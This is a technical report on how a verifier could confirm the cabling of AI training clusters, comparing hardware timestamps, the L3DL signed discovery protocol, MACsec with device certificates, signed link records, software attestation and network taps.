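Measurements from one of the MRC clusters give an idea of how much delay a switch adds. Araujo and colleagues sent two-byte messages between pairs of NICs and took half the time until the sender received confirmation. The result was 5.09 µs for two NICs on the same leaf, where the path has one switch, and 6.54 µs for NICs on different leaves, where it has three. The delay per extra switch is

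(6.54 − 5.09) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.7 µs

or 725 ns before rounding. This includes the fibre and optics of the two additional links. If those links had 40 metres of fibre in total, the fibre would account for 200 ns of the 1,450 ns difference, leaving about 625 ns for each switch.

To tell a normal link from one with something added, a verifier can set a limit halfway between the two expected delays. The measurement error must then be less than half the added delay:

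| Added to the link | Extra delay in one direction | Largest acceptable error |
|---|---|---|
| One packet switch | About 725 ns | About 360 ns |
| 20 metres of fibre | 100 ns | 50 ns |
| 2 metres of fibre | 10 ns | 5 ns |

An operator could try to hide the relay's delay by using a shorter cable than declared. A delay of 725 ns corresponds to 145 metres of fibre, so this would work only on links declared to be longer than that. Timing is therefore most useful for links within a room and least useful for long links between buildings, unless the verifier can independently confirm the cable's length.

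A device that repeats the signal without reading the packets might add much less delay than a switch. But it couldn't insert packets from hidden accelerators into the stream, so it would be of little use for joining them to the cluster.

### What hardware timestamps can detect

The MRC figures come from measurements between NICs, and more than 4 µs of each one is fixed overhead. A verifier who wants to test a single link needs timestamps from the ports at its two ends. Lei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SyncWise*, describe a standard way to do this for data center clocks. Port A sends a message at time A1, and port B receives it at B1. B replies at B2, and A receives the reply at A2. The delay in one direction is

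((A2 − A1) − (B2 − B1)) ÷ 2

The two clocks don't have to agree, because each subtraction uses readings from only one of them. Suppose L3 receives S1's reply 500 ns after sending its message, and S1 took 300 ns to answer. The one-way delay is half the difference, or 100 ns, which matches 20 metres of fibre. With an extra switch in the middle, the reply would arrive after 1,950 ns and the calculated delay would be 825 ns.

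Current NICs can record such times accurately enough. Hirofuchi and Fukai (2026), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Accurate Scheduling and Hardware Timestamping*, connected an NVIDIA ConnectX-7 directly to a precise measuring device. The NIC's timestamps varied by about ±7 to 8 ns and had a resolution of 2 ns. If both directions of the exchange had errors of that size, the calculated delay would be wrong by at most about 8 ns, equivalent to 1.6 metres of fibre. That is easily accurate enough to detect a packet switch or 20 metres of extra fibre, but detecting 2 metres would require averaging many measurements.

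Their test ran at 10 Gb/s, but AI fabrics use ports of 100 Gb/s or more. Faster optics process the signal more, and Lei and colleagues list transceiver design and switch layout among the sources of fixed delay differences. A verifier would therefore need a reference measurement from a link known to be direct for each type of port and transceiver. It would need a new one whenever the operator changed the parts.

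The reply doesn't have to be fast if the timestamps are good. In the ConnectX-7 test, the two clocks drifted apart by about 470 ns in 100 ms. If S1's software took a millisecond to reply, drift at that rate would add only about 2 ns to the error.

Google already synchronizes data center clocks closely enough for one-way measurements across several switches. *Firefly* (Dalal and Li, 2026) reports that its NICs stay within 10 ns of one another. Firefly does this by discarding measurements that packet queues have probably delayed. A verifier could similarly repeat a test many times and use the shortest result, because queues can only add delay. A relay would add delay to every measurement, including the shortest.

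If the operator controls the switches and NICs and is willing to misreport, these schemes compare as follows:

| Property | Keyed hash | Digital signature | Signature with timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic origin | Poor: anyone who can check a code can also create one | Good if the verifier knows whose key it is | Same as for a signature |
| True links | Poor: the operator holds the key | Partial: a relay can pass signed messages along | Good on short links if the timestamps are honest |
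| Completeness | Poor: a cable to unlisted equipment produces no valid message | Poor: the operator can leave X without a key | Poor: nobody times a link that is not on the list |
| Freshness | Partial: depends on whether the key changes | Partial: the signed message needs a date or random number | Good if the reply includes the verifier's random number |
| Independence | None | None | None if the operator's devices record the times |

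The operator could defeat the timing check by changing the timestamps. In the example with the extra switch, if S1 reported that it took 1,750 ns to answer instead of 300 ns, the calculated delay would fall back to 100 ns. Signing the timestamps wouldn't prevent this if the operator's software supplied them to the signing program.

An inspector who doesn't want to rely on S1 could unplug the cable there and connect an instrument with a known response time. If L3's timestamps are also in doubt, the inspector would need an instrument at each end. This would test the cable itself but take the link out of service, and the inspector would have to make sure that nobody changed the cabling when reconnecting it.

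## L3DL: a discovery protocol with signatures

The experiments with software-defined networks kept the key in a central controller, so a valid signature showed only that the controller had written the message. *Layer-3 Discovery and Liveness* (Bush, Austein and colleagues, 2025), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes a protocol, L3DL, that lets every switch hold its own key and sign its own messages. L3DL is designed for data centers with around 10,000 switches. Its main purpose is to supply the routing protocol BGP-SPF with the neighbours and addresses on each link. Each switch that runs BGP-SPF uses this information to calculate the shortest paths through the network.

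### A session between L1 and S2

In the six-switch example, port 2 of L1 connects to port 1 of S2. If both switches run L3DL with signatures, they set up a session like this:

1. **HELLO.** Each switch sends an empty message to a group address, normally the "nearest bridge" address that LLDP also uses. The other switch learns the sender's hardware address from it. Neither switch can sign its HELLO, because they haven't exchanged keys yet.
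2. **OPEN.** After a random delay of up to five seconds, each switch sends an OPEN message directly to the other's hardware address. It contains the sender's identifier and port number, its public key, a number that distinguishes this OPEN from others, and optional labels such as "leaf" or "spine". The sender signs the message with its private key, which proves that it holds that key.
3. **ACK.** Each switch checks the other's signature and returns a signed acknowledgement. If none arrives within a second, the sender tries again, by default up to three times.
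4. **Addresses.** Each switch announces the network addresses on its port in a signed message, and the other acknowledges it.
5. **KEEPALIVE.** The switches keep sending short unsigned messages. A switch that receives nothing for 30 seconds treats the link as down, whereas an LLDP entry normally lasts two minutes.

*Layer-3 Discovery and Liveness Signing* (Bush, Housley and Austein, 2024) had OPEN also carry a certificate for the public key. In the latest draft, the operator supplies the certificate separately.

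An L3DL link does not always correspond to one cable. Two virtual networks on the same cable count as two links. The operator can also send HELLOs to a different group address that ordinary switches forward, so two L3DL neighbours may have other switches between them. OPEN doesn't record which address the HELLO used, so a verifier would have to look it up in the switch's configuration.

Even with the nearest-bridge address, the one-hop limit applies only to HELLO. Ordinary switches forward the later messages, so a relay needs special handling only for HELLO.

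### What the signatures cover

L1's signed OPEN shows a verifier that the holder of a particular key announced itself as port 2 of L1, but it doesn't mention S2. S2's acknowledgement gives only the type of message received and any error, so it omits L1's identifier and the number in L1's OPEN. None of the standard messages therefore contains a signed statement that port 2 of L1 connects to port 1 of S2.

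A verifier could match L1's signed network address with S2's, because BGP-SPF can use the link only if the addresses at its two ends are compatible, for example in the same small range. A match would show which ports the operator had configured as a pair, but not where the cable went.

L3DL lets vendors define their own message types, so a vendor could add a signed receipt. S2 would confirm that it had received a particular OPEN from L1 on port 1 at a particular time, and L1 would do the same for S2's OPEN. The switches would also have to store these messages, because L3DL passes identifiers and addresses to the routing protocol without the signatures.

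The existing signatures are weak evidence of when a switch sent a message. The number in an OPEN can be a timestamp or random, and its purpose is to detect accidental repeats. The receiver doesn't choose it, so it isn't a challenge. The signed fields don't appear to stop someone from recording one of S2's sessions and replaying it to L1 after S2 has gone.

Bush and colleagues leave KEEPALIVE messages unsigned to save computation, and they warn that an attacker could use fake ones to make a dead session look alive. Signing them would not help much in the current format, because a KEEPALIVE has no content. The signature would cover the same bytes every time, so anyone could replay it.

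### Trust on first use and the trust anchor

To attribute a signature to S2, the verifier has to know that the key belongs to S2. L3DL provides two ways to decide whether to accept a key.

With trust on first use, S2 generates its own key pair and L1 accepts the public key without checking whose it is. L1 can then tell that every signed message in the session came from the holder of that key, but it has no evidence of who the holder is.

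A verifier can learn more by comparing the keys recorded on several links. L3DL allows a switch to use one key for all its ports, and if S2 does this, all four leaves should record the same key for it. If the operator moves L3's cable from S2 to X and configures X to use S2's identifier, L3 will record a different key from the other three leaves, which gives the verifier a reason to trace the cable. The operator can avoid this mismatch by copying S2's private key to X, or can make differing keys normal by giving S2 a different key for every port from the start.

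The alternative is a trust anchor, a key that every switch has in advance. Whoever holds its private half approves S2's public key by signing it:

certificate = Sign(anchor's private key, S2's public key)

L1 checks the certificate before accepting the OPEN, and a verifier with the anchor's public key can repeat the check. A successful check shows that the anchor's holder approved the key that signed S2's messages. Bush and colleagues give the network's own security team as an example of a holder.

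However, the certificate is only a signature over a key and contains no device name, so if the anchor's holder has approved a key for X, X can claim S2's identifier and pass the check. Bush and colleagues suggest that automated setup could restrict which certificates each port accepts, though this would complicate changing keys. Otherwise, a verifier would need a trustworthy list of which key belongs to which switch, or certificates that identify the hardware, as some factory-installed ones do.

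The operator decides whether to use certificates, trust on first use or no signatures at all, so knowing that a fabric runs L3DL does not tell a verifier that its switches sign anything. With signatures on, and the switches' stored messages as evidence, the scores are:

| Property | Trust on first use | Trust anchor held by the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic origin | Partial: one key holder signed the session, but nobody has approved the key | Partial: the operator approved the key, but the certificate doesn't name a switch |
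| True links | Good against accidents, poor against deception | The same, since the operator can approve a key for any device |
| Completeness | Poor: the operator can turn L3DL off on any port | Poor, for the same reason |
| Freshness | Partial: links time out after 30 seconds, but someone could replay messages | The same |
| Independence | None: the operator administers both switches | None: the operator also holds the anchor |

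### From proposed standard to expired draft

The IETF's Link State Vector Routing (LSVR) working group took on L3DL in April 2019 and asked for final comments in May 2020. According to *Layer-3 Discovery and Liveness* (2025), the few comments were favourable, but the group postponed advancing the draft until it had revised its charter.

Signing remained in a separate draft until February 2024, when Bush merged it into the main one. The next day, the IETF changed the intended status from Proposed Standard to Experimental. In March 2025, a supervising director told the group to explain why L3DL was an experiment before submitting it for approval, according to the meeting minutes (IETF, 2025).

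That same month, Valery Smyslov reviewed version 14 for the IETF's security directorate and concluded that it had issues. Smyslov, in *Secdir last call review of draft-ietf-lsvr-l3dl-14*, compared using L3DL on a wide-area network to taking a pond boat out on the ocean. Bush and colleagues posted version 15 five weeks later, with changes on several of the points:

| Smyslov's objection to version 14 | Version 15 |
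|---|---|
| The text refers to a certificate in OPEN, but the message format has no field for one | The operator supplies the certificate separately |
| An attacker could use trust on first use to take over a session that had used certificates | A resumed session must keep its earlier method or move to certificates |
| Messages that may contain keys for BGP "should" be signed, not "must" | Senders must sign them |
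| There is no way to update the trust anchor | The authors call this "a bit beyond the scope" and refer to another standard |
| The protocol's security is too limited for wide-area networks | Wide-area use is still possible, but only within the operator's scope of trust and preferably with certificates |

The change to session takeover looks incomplete because the new rule covers only an OPEN that resumes an earlier session. An attacker could instead send an OPEN that indicates a restart, and a switch that still allows trust on first use might accept it.

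Version 15 also has contradictions that could stop two vendors' products from working together. For example, it gives both one second and ten seconds as the default interval between KEEPALIVEs. It also doesn't explain how L1 gets S2's certificate now that OPEN no longer carries it.

The draft expired on 2 November 2025 without becoming an RFC, the IETF's final form of publication. BGP-SPF was published as RFC 9815, according to IETF slides from July 2025. The draft's only sign of an L3DL implementation is a line thanking an engineer for comments "during implementation". It names no product and gives no test results.

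In March 2026, Patel and Lindem announced a plan to ask the LSVR group to adopt Layer-3 Neighbor Discovery (L3ND) in place of L3DL (*IETF 125 LSVR L3DL and L3ND*, 2026). L3ND was still an individual proposal in July, and the agenda for that month's meeting had no item on either protocol (IETF, 2026).

*Layer-3 Neighbor Discovery* (Bush, Housley and colleagues, 2026) removes the signatures from the messages and relies on TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. TLS uses fresh random numbers from both sides, so L1 could no longer mistake a recording of an old session for S2. But once the connection is running, both switches share the keys that protect it, as with SNMPv3, so a stored message doesn't prove to a verifier which switch wrote it.

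The L3ND draft also describes a certificate only for the server, which is the switch with the lower network address. If L1 is the server, S2 can check L1's certificate, but L1 has no certificate from S2 to check. However, one option puts the server's network address in its certificate, which identifies the device better than L3DL's certificates do.

### Why LLDP stayed dominant

Operators showed little interest in signed discovery. In 2018 Bush e-mailed the working group to ask what the protocol's security should protect against, and got no reply for a month. *Security Debate* (2018), an IETF slide deck on that question, includes a "crude guess" that 92.3 percent of problems would come from miswired cables. One person who eventually replied thought Ethernet's existing port authentication might be enough. Plain LLDP can already find miswired cables, so an operator who mainly worries about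 them gains little from signatures.

IEEE 802.1, the group that maintains LLDP, also objected to L3DL, first in 2019 and again in March 2025. In the later letter, *Liaison to IETF LSVR work group on l3dl (Layer-3 Discovery and Liveness)* (2025), the group argued that having several discovery protocols was undesirable for the industry and that any new one should be compatible with LLDP.

L3DL's technical advantage had also shrunk by then. Bottorff (2025) explains in *LLDP Between LSVR Routers* that the IEEE designed its 2022 amendment, which lets LLDP information span many frames, to meet this working group's requirements. LLDP's chassis and port IDs serve the same purpose as L3DL's identifier, and new LLDP fields could carry the addresses that BGP-SPF needs. L3DL, by contrast, needed a new Ethernet type code and a new group address from the IEEE.

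According to IETF (2025) minutes of a July 2025 meeting, Patel was willing to use LLDP as much as possible but first wanted to discuss the reasons for L3DL's design. Bottorff saw no advantage in keeping L3DL for the remaining data. The chairs wanted a decision before the next meeting. A year later, IETF slides still listed the reply to the IEEE's letter as unsent.

Operators of AI fabrics have even less reason to switch to L3DL. It exists mainly to support BGP-SPF, but OpenAI's MRC clusters have fixed routes and NVIDIA's Spectrum-X uses ordinary BGP. These operators would use L3DL only for discovery, which LLDP already does on the equipment they own.

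Bottorff recommends securing LLDP with MACsec, which protects the traffic on a link. Like L3ND's use of TLS, this would help two neighbours trust each other's messages without giving a third party a signature to check.

### The cost of signing every link

Cost is a weaker explanation for the lack of signatures, even in very large clusters. The full-size MRC design has 131,072 NICs and eight planes, each with 512 leaves and 256 spines:

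NIC links: 131,072 × 8 = 1,048,576

leaf–spine links: 8 × 512 × 256 = 1,048,576

If both ends of every link sign one message, that makes about 4.2 million signatures. Each switch produces 512, one per port, and each NIC produces 8.

The total size depends on the signature method. Ed25519 is a compact elliptic-curve method, and ML-DSA-44 is a quantum-resistant one. L3DL requires switches to support RSA signatures, but also allows any method registered for signing DNS zones (records in the internet's naming system). Ed25519 is registered, and L3DL would also allow ML-DSA-44 if the registry listed it. The figures for OPEN below assume a 12-byte identifier and one label.

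| | Ed25519 | ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|
| One signature | 64 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| One round, with both ends of every link signing | 268 MB | 10.2 GB |
| A round every hour for a day | 6.4 GB | 244 GB |
| An OPEN message with its public key and signature | 130 bytes | 3,766 bytes |
| Standard Ethernet frames needed for that OPEN | 1 | 3 |

A standard Ethernet frame carries 1,500 bytes of data, so a single ML-DSA-44 signature does not fit. L3DL splits a long message into numbered pieces, each with a 12-byte header, which leaves 1,488 bytes per frame for content. The receiver reassembles the pieces, and if one is lost, the sender has to resend the whole message. Many data centers allow frames of about 9,000 bytes, which would hold the entire OPEN.

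In a full L3DL session with one address announcement from each end, each switch signs an OPEN, an announcement and two acknowledgements, making eight signed messages per link. With ML-DSA-44, the signatures total about 41 GB across the fabric but 19 kB per link, which a 100 Gb/s port can send in less than two microseconds.

Processing is also manageable unless the rounds are very frequent. A verifier checking 10,000 signatures a second would need about seven minutes for the whole fabric. Signing a KEEPALIVE on every port each second would take 512 signatures a second, which helps explain why Bush and colleagues left KEEPALIVEs unsigned.

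### Approving, replacing and withdrawing keys

Managing the keys would be harder than computing the signatures. If the operator holds the trust anchor, it can approve a key for X or for a switch that doesn't exist. A regulator could hold the anchor instead, but the operator would then need its approval to add a replacement switch to the fabric. The regulator could speed up repairs by approving spare keys in advance, though the operator might put those keys in undeclared switches.

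Replacing 1 percent of the design's 6,144 switches in a year would mean 61 replacements, more than one a week, each bringing a new key to 512 links. A working switch can use L3DL's NEWKEY message to sign its new key with its old one, so a verifier who kept these messages could follow the change. But a failed switch can't sign its successor's key, so from the neighbours' records alone, a legitimate replacement would look the same as a substitute that the operator wanted to hide.

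The failed switch's key also remains valid. L3DL's certificates have no expiry date, and the protocol has no list of withdrawn ones, so the switch could go back into service elsewhere under any name. Changing the trust anchor would invalidate the old switch's certificate, but someone would then have to approve new certificates for all 137,216 switches and NICs, assuming one key each. Bush and colleagues leave the procedure for changing the anchor to other standards.

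Signatures don't expose silent ports either. If the operator turns off L3DL on port 7 of L3, no session with X starts, and the signed messages from the 24 declared links stay the same.

L3 would have to sign a list of all its ports, including empty ones, to cover port 7. This would take fewer signatures than signing every link separately. In the full-size design, signing one list per switch and NIC would take 137,216 signatures, totaling about 9 MB with Ed25519 or 332 MB with ML-DSA-44.

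## MACsec and device certificates: from an authenticated link to a signed record

L3DL would have put a signing key in every switch, but operators would have had to adopt a new discovery protocol. Older IEEE standards already let two switches authenticate each other with certificates and then protect every frame on the cable between them. But these standards are meant to keep intruders off a network, and they don't leave a record that a verifier could check.

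### From a factory certificate to a protected frame

In the six-switch example, port 2 of L1 connects to port 1 of S2. If the operator uses the full set of standards, the link starts up like this:

1. **Device certificate (802.1AR).** Before delivery, the manufacturer gives each switch a private key and a certificate that identifies the device, for instance by serial number. The operator can add its own certificate later.
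2. **Login (802.1X).** At first, each port passes only the messages needed for authentication. L1 logs in with its certificate, using a version of the TLS handshake called EAP-TLS. Normally S2 just passes the messages to a central authentication server, which checks the certificate.
3. **Master key.** After a successful login, L1 and S2 hold the same secret, the connectivity association key (CAK).
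4. **Key agreement (MKA).** Each switch proves to the other that it has the CAK. One of them then creates a session key and sends it to the other in encrypted form.
5. **Frame protection (802.1AE, or MACsec).** The switches encrypt each frame with the session key and add a check value. The receiver drops any frame whose check value is wrong.

IEEE (2020), in the current edition of 802.1X, calculates the CAK from the login secret and the hardware addresses of the two ports:

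CAK = KDF(login secret, label, lower address | higher address, length)

The addresses give different links different keys, but they don't identify the devices that logged in. The switches may also store the CAK and use it later on other ports, so the CAK isn't evidence of which port the login used.

The login may also check only one switch's certificate. If the authentication server is a separate machine, L1 and the server check each other, and nobody checks S2's certificate. Two switches can each log in to the other, but MKA then bases the session's keys on only one of the two logins. The operator can also skip certificates by entering the same key on both switches, as Extreme Networks' *MACsec Overview* describes. Any device with that key can take S2's place.

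Even a certificate login may be old. Links between switches have to recover from a power failure before the central server is reachable, so IEEE lets the switches restart with a stored key. A session that began this morning could therefore depend on a login from last year.

### LLDP inside or outside the protected channel

The switch maker's defaults and the operator's settings determine whether LLDP messages get this protection. Arista's switches encrypt LLDP with everything else by default, but the operator can let it bypass MACsec. Since software release 4.26.0F, the switches can also exchange LLDP messages before they have agreed on keys. On Extreme Networks switches, by contrast, ports that use 802.1X send no LLDP messages until a client has authenticated.

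If L3 accepts LLDP only through the protected channel, X can't impersonate S2 without the link's key. But MACsec protects an LLDP message without checking its contents, so a switch that logged in with S2's certificate could still announce itself as S1. A verifier should therefore ask for the login certificate along with each neighbour entry, and for each port's bypass setting. The SONiC neighbour table that Savka describes has no field for either.

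A MACsec session also doesn't prove that a single cable connects two switches. Nokia describes sessions between devices separated by other switches, and Juniper lets the operator change the address on key agreement messages so that a provider's network will forward them. MACsec leaves the hardware addresses in each frame readable, so a relay can forward frames without any keys.

However, the relay is less useful than it was with signed LLDP. If X sits between L3 and S2 and only relays their frames, it can't insert packets from its hidden accelerators, because S2 would drop them. For this to work, S2 must be set to refuse unprotected frames, which Cisco's *Configuring MACsec Encryption* describes as a policy setting. To insert packets, X would need the key from the operator. The operator could easily supply a key that someone typed in, but would need altered software on L3 or S2 to export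 one created by a certificate login.

### Which switches can do this at full speed

A port in an AI fabric runs at 100 to 800 Gb/s, so the switch needs dedicated hardware to encrypt every frame without slowing down. Arista advertises full-speed encryption on 10 to 400 Gb/s ports in its R3 series of routers. That range would cover the MRC design's 100 Gb/s ports but not SAKURAONE's 800 Gb/s uplinks. Arista aims the feature at links between data centers and at shared buildings.

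Vaidya lists MACsec among the security options for AI Ethernet, along with Ultra Ethernet's group keys. The same presentation places Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 inside clusters and its Jericho4 between sites, but its security list describes types of network, so it doesn't show that either chip encrypts at full speed. A family name such as NVIDIA's Spectrum or Cisco's Silicon One doesn't show this either, because MACsec support can vary by model and even by port. For example, according to Extreme Networks' *Limitations*, a 40 Gb/s port on some of the company's switches supports MACsec only when split into four 10 Gb/s ports. A verifier would need the data sheet for each model in the fabric.

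Operators have more reason to encrypt links between sites, where the fibre leaves their property. In May 2026 Arista added a setting that encrypts links between data centers and leaves links within each one unencrypted. The setting appears to be for monitoring networks, which copy traffic to analysis tools, rather than for AI fabrics. The same reasoning applies to a cluster spread over several buildings.

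Inside a building, MACsec adds little overhead to training traffic. On Extreme Networks' switches, it adds 32 bytes to each packet, which is 0.8 percent of a 4-kilobyte packet but half the size of a 64-byte acknowledgement. A stronger objection is that each switch decrypts the traffic before forwarding it. An AI company that worries about compromised switches would prefer encryption between NICs, as in Ultra Ethernet, and would gain little privacy from adding MACsec.

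A switch without encryption hardware can still authenticate its neighbours. IEEE describes using 802.1X without MACsec where the cables are physically secure and the main worry is wiring errors, for instance at a patch panel that many parties share. But without MACsec, data frames have no check value, so X could relay the authentication messages and add its own traffic.

### Why an authenticated session is not evidence

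As evidence, MACsec's session key has the same weakness as Ultra Ethernet's group keys. Anyone who has the key needed to check a recording of the traffic between L1 and S2 could also have used it to forge that recording.

During the certificate login, L1 signs part of the TLS handshake. If S2 stored the whole handshake, that record could help prove that L1's key was used in a login. But the signature doesn't cover either port number, and a switch has no operational reason to keep the handshake.

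TLS between a switch and its controller has a similar limit. In *Applying COSE Signatures for YANG Data Provenance*, a draft for the IETF, Lopez, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out that a secure connection can establish the origin of live data but not of data that someone has since stored, processed or combined. A topology map combines data from many switches, so the TLS connections can't show a verifier where that data came from.

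### The Autonomic Control Plane

The standard *An Autonomic Control Plane (ACP)* (RFC 8994), by Eckert, Behringer and Bjarnason, specifies a network that sets up its own secure management channels, even before anyone has configured the devices. Each device stores a certificate with its record of each neighbour.

Each device announces itself on every interface in an unprotected message, sent once a minute by default. The message omits the certificate, which could make it too long for one packet. A neighbour that receives the message starts a secure connection, in which each device proves that it holds its private key and shows a certificate for the same domain. The IETF specification requires every device to keep an adjacency table that lists each neighbour's identifier, address and certificate, and the local interface on which the device found it.

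If the six switches ran this protocol, L1's table could link port 2 to S2's certificate, which an LLDP table can't do. But the required fields don't include S2's port number, and L1 doesn't sign the table. Ordinary switches may also forward the announcements, so a neighbour listed in the table can be more than one cable away. As with L3DL, an operator who held the trust anchor could issue a certificate to X.

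According to the specification, a device reveals its certificate to anyone who tries to set up a secure connection, even if the attempt fails. An inspector could therefore plug a laptop into a switch and read the switch's certificate, possibly including its serial number, without a password. The specification warns that attackers could use this too, since a serial number often reveals the type of device.

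### A signed record for the link between L1 and S2

A useful record would identify both switches and both ports, and both switches would sign it. No current standard defines one for cabling, but the parts exist. For L1 and S2, it could contain:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Verifier's random number, N | 32 bytes that the verifier chose that day |
| Time | 12:00:03 on the day of the request |
| First end | L1's certificate, port 2 |
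| Second end | S2's certificate, port 1 |
| Session | The name of the CAK, which doesn't reveal the key |
| Signatures | L1's signature and S2's countersignature |

The switches would produce it in these steps:

1. The verifier sends N to both switches through the operator's management network.
2. L1 sends N, its certificate and its port number to S2 through the cable.
3. S2 observes that this message arrived on port 1. It replies with its own certificate and port number.
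4. L1 puts the fields into a record, r, signs it and sends it to S2.
5. S2 compares r with what it received and observed. If they match, S2 adds its countersignature.

In symbols:

s₁ = Sign(L1's private key, r)

s₂ = Sign(S2's private key, (r, s₁))

The verifier checks both signatures, confirms that the certificates come from the switches' manufacturers, and compares N with the number it sent. No port should appear in more than one record. Both switches sign a statement about the same pair of ports, whereas in L3DL each switch signs its own announcement.

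The record would make several kinds of tampering visible:

| What the operator does | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| Changes a port number in the controller's database | Both signatures are invalid |
| Sends last month's record | N is wrong |
| Connects X in place of S2, without access to S2's key | No valid countersignature |
| Deletes the whole record | Nothing, unless L1 or S2 also signed a list of its ports |
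| Turns off discovery on port 7 of L3 | Nothing, unless L3 signed an honest list that includes port 7 |

As with L3DL, each switch would also have to sign a list of all its ports, with the same N, to cover the last two rows. For each port, the list would give either the link's record or the port's state, such as "no light" or "light, but no authenticated neighbour". An honest L3 would report "light, but no authenticated neighbour" for port 7 even if X stayed silent.

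### Signing YANG data

Lopez and colleagues' draft could supply the format for the records and the port lists. LLDP and 802.1X both have YANG models, so a switch could sign its neighbour table and the status of its logins in the same way.

A signature covers exact bytes, and two programs may write the same fields in a different order, so the signer first puts the data into a standard form. It then signs the result using COSE, a compact signature format, and stores the signature beside the data. A second device can countersign without changing the first signature, as S2 does in step 5. Signatures can also be nested. If L1 signs each link record and then the whole list, the outer signature covers the inner ones and becomes invalid if anyone removes a record.

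A verifier needs to know what each signature covers. When a switch sends YANG data as a notification, the signature covers the contents but not the envelope, which holds the hostname, the time and a sequence number. An operator could change the time from March to today and the signature would still be valid. The signed record itself should therefore include N, the time and the switch's identity.

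The draft also lets either a controller or the individual devices hold the signing keys. A verifier should insist that the devices hold them, because the operator runs the controller.

The format isn't finished. In an April security review, *Early Review of draft-ietf-opsawg-yang-provenance-04*, Roca (2026) judged the draft "not ready". By July its authors believed it was mature enough for final comments, but slides from that month's meeting (IETF, 2026) call the standard form for YANG data "the big elephant in the room". Version 08, from October, is still a working group document.

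### What the switch's software still has to do honestly

Lopez and colleagues exclude a threat that is important here, a legitimate key holder that signs false data. A security chip can keep S2's private key from leaving the switch, but it normally signs whatever the switch's software gives it. An operator who controls that software can make S2 sign a record for a cable that doesn't exist, or a port list that falsely shows port 7 as dark.

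The operator doesn't have to copy S2's key to X. Suppose X takes S2's place at the end of L3's cable. When L3 requests a countersignature, X can forward the request to the real S2 over the management network, and altered software on S2 can sign it. L3 runs genuine software, and both signatures are valid. Timing the reply could reveal the forwarding, but only if the verifier can trust the timestamps.

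The verifier therefore also needs evidence of what software each switch is running. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) describes a method in which a device uses its built-in key to sign claims about itself, which can include a hash of its software. The hash shows which program S2 is running, but not whether that program reports S2's ports accurately. The article gives the example of a government that compels a cloud company to install a compromised version, in which case the hash alone is useless to customers.

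The Trusted Computing Group suggests two ways to make the hash meaningful. An auditor could examine a vendor's software once on behalf of all its customers, or the vendor could publish every version it deploys in a log that nobody can secretly alter. SONiC's public source code would make an audit easier, but the verifier would also have to confirm that the program on the switch was built from the audited code.

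Even genuine software can sign false records if an administrator can change its data while it runs. For example, a signing program that read from SONiC's neighbour database would sign any edited entry. The audited version would have to take port and neighbour data directly from the components that receive it, and prevent the operator from changing it on the way. Engineers would lose access they use to repair faults, so operators would probably resist this.

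The scores below assume certificate login for MACsec. For the record, they assume that each switch also signs a complete port list.

| Property | MACsec session | Signed record, operator controls the software | Signed record, audited software the operator can't alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic origin | None for a third party: both ends share the keys | Good: each signature belongs to an identified switch | Good |
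| True links | Good against accidents, partial against deception | Poor against deception: S2 can sign for X | Good, except for a relay between the two ends |
| Completeness | Poor: X's port can run without MACsec | Poor: L3 can leave port 7 out of its list | Good for the ports of declared switches |
| Freshness | Good for the two switches, none for a third party | Partial: N dates the signature but not the observation | Good |
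| Independence | None | None | Partial: the operator still controls the cables and which switches it declares |

Attestation can also fail for innocent reasons. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one wrong result could condemn hardware worth millions. A verifier who receives no valid signature from a spine switch should therefore inspect it before concluding that the operator tampered with it.

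## Network taps and other proposals for inspecting AI clusters

A signed port list, even from audited software, comes from switches that the operator owns. Researchers who design inspection schemes for AI treaties mostly avoid relying on those switches. They propose attaching the verifier's own equipment, usually a network tap, to the cluster's cables. A tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. On optical fibre, it can use a splitter, a piece of fused glass that diverts 5 or 10 percent of the light.

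### From a user's request to a stored hash

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a complete scheme for two hostile governments. It taps the front-end link between a monitored group of servers and the outside world. A user's request to an AI model goes through these steps:

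1. The request arrives over the front-end link and the answer leaves the same way. The tap copies both, along with everything else on the link, such as file transfers and administrators' logins.
2. The tap hashes the contents of the packets in groups, without interpreting them.
3. The hashes leave on a fibre with a splitter, so the operator and the verifier receive the same ones.
4. The operator recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. It keeps the traffic and writes a manifest of what it contained.
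5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator loads the matching traffic into isolated computers inside its own data center, which repeat the AI computation and check it against the agreed rules.

The verifier never sees the traffic, and the operator can't alter it afterwards without changing the hash.

An operator might still hide messages in the timing or headers of packets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway designed to prevent this on every link between a data center and the outside world. The gateway replaces free header fields with random numbers that the operator and the verifier both contribute to, and releases packets on a fixed schedule. The verifier supplies the processor that calculates the hashes, and the operator supplies the one that forwards them. Each side watches the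 other's output through a splitter, so neither has to trust the other's chips.

If a fraction p of these records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks detect misreporting of 0.1 percent with 96 percent confidence, however large the data center is.

### Why the back-end fabric stays untapped

Front-end links carry little traffic for the amount of computing behind them. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), Cankaya estimates that 256 NVIDIA H100 GPUs serving a language model at full capacity send out about 0.77 Gb/s. Even with 100 times as much traffic, the tap hardware for a 200,000-GPU site would cost about $885,000, or 0.01 percent of the site's cost. This figure covers only materials, not the guards and inspections that stop an operator from bypassing the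 taps.

The back-end fabric is much harder. The same 256 GPUs can exchange data with other groups through 512 ports at 400 Gb/s each, for a total of 204.8 Tb/s. OpenAI's MRC design gives the same total, since 256 GPUs fill one leaf in each of eight planes and those eight leaves together have 2,048 uplinks at 100 Gb/s each. Cankaya's research note rules out storing all of this traffic. It suggests putting a splitter on every link and using an optical selector to connect one randomly chosen link at a time to the recording equipment. The estimated cost is 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the data center's.

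Splitters also weaken the light on the working link. Cankaya expects that diverting 10 percent of it would measurably increase failures, which operators of large fabrics would notice because many of their optical cables already malfunction. Copper cables can't be split passively, so optical taps can't capture traffic that stays inside a copper-connected rack.

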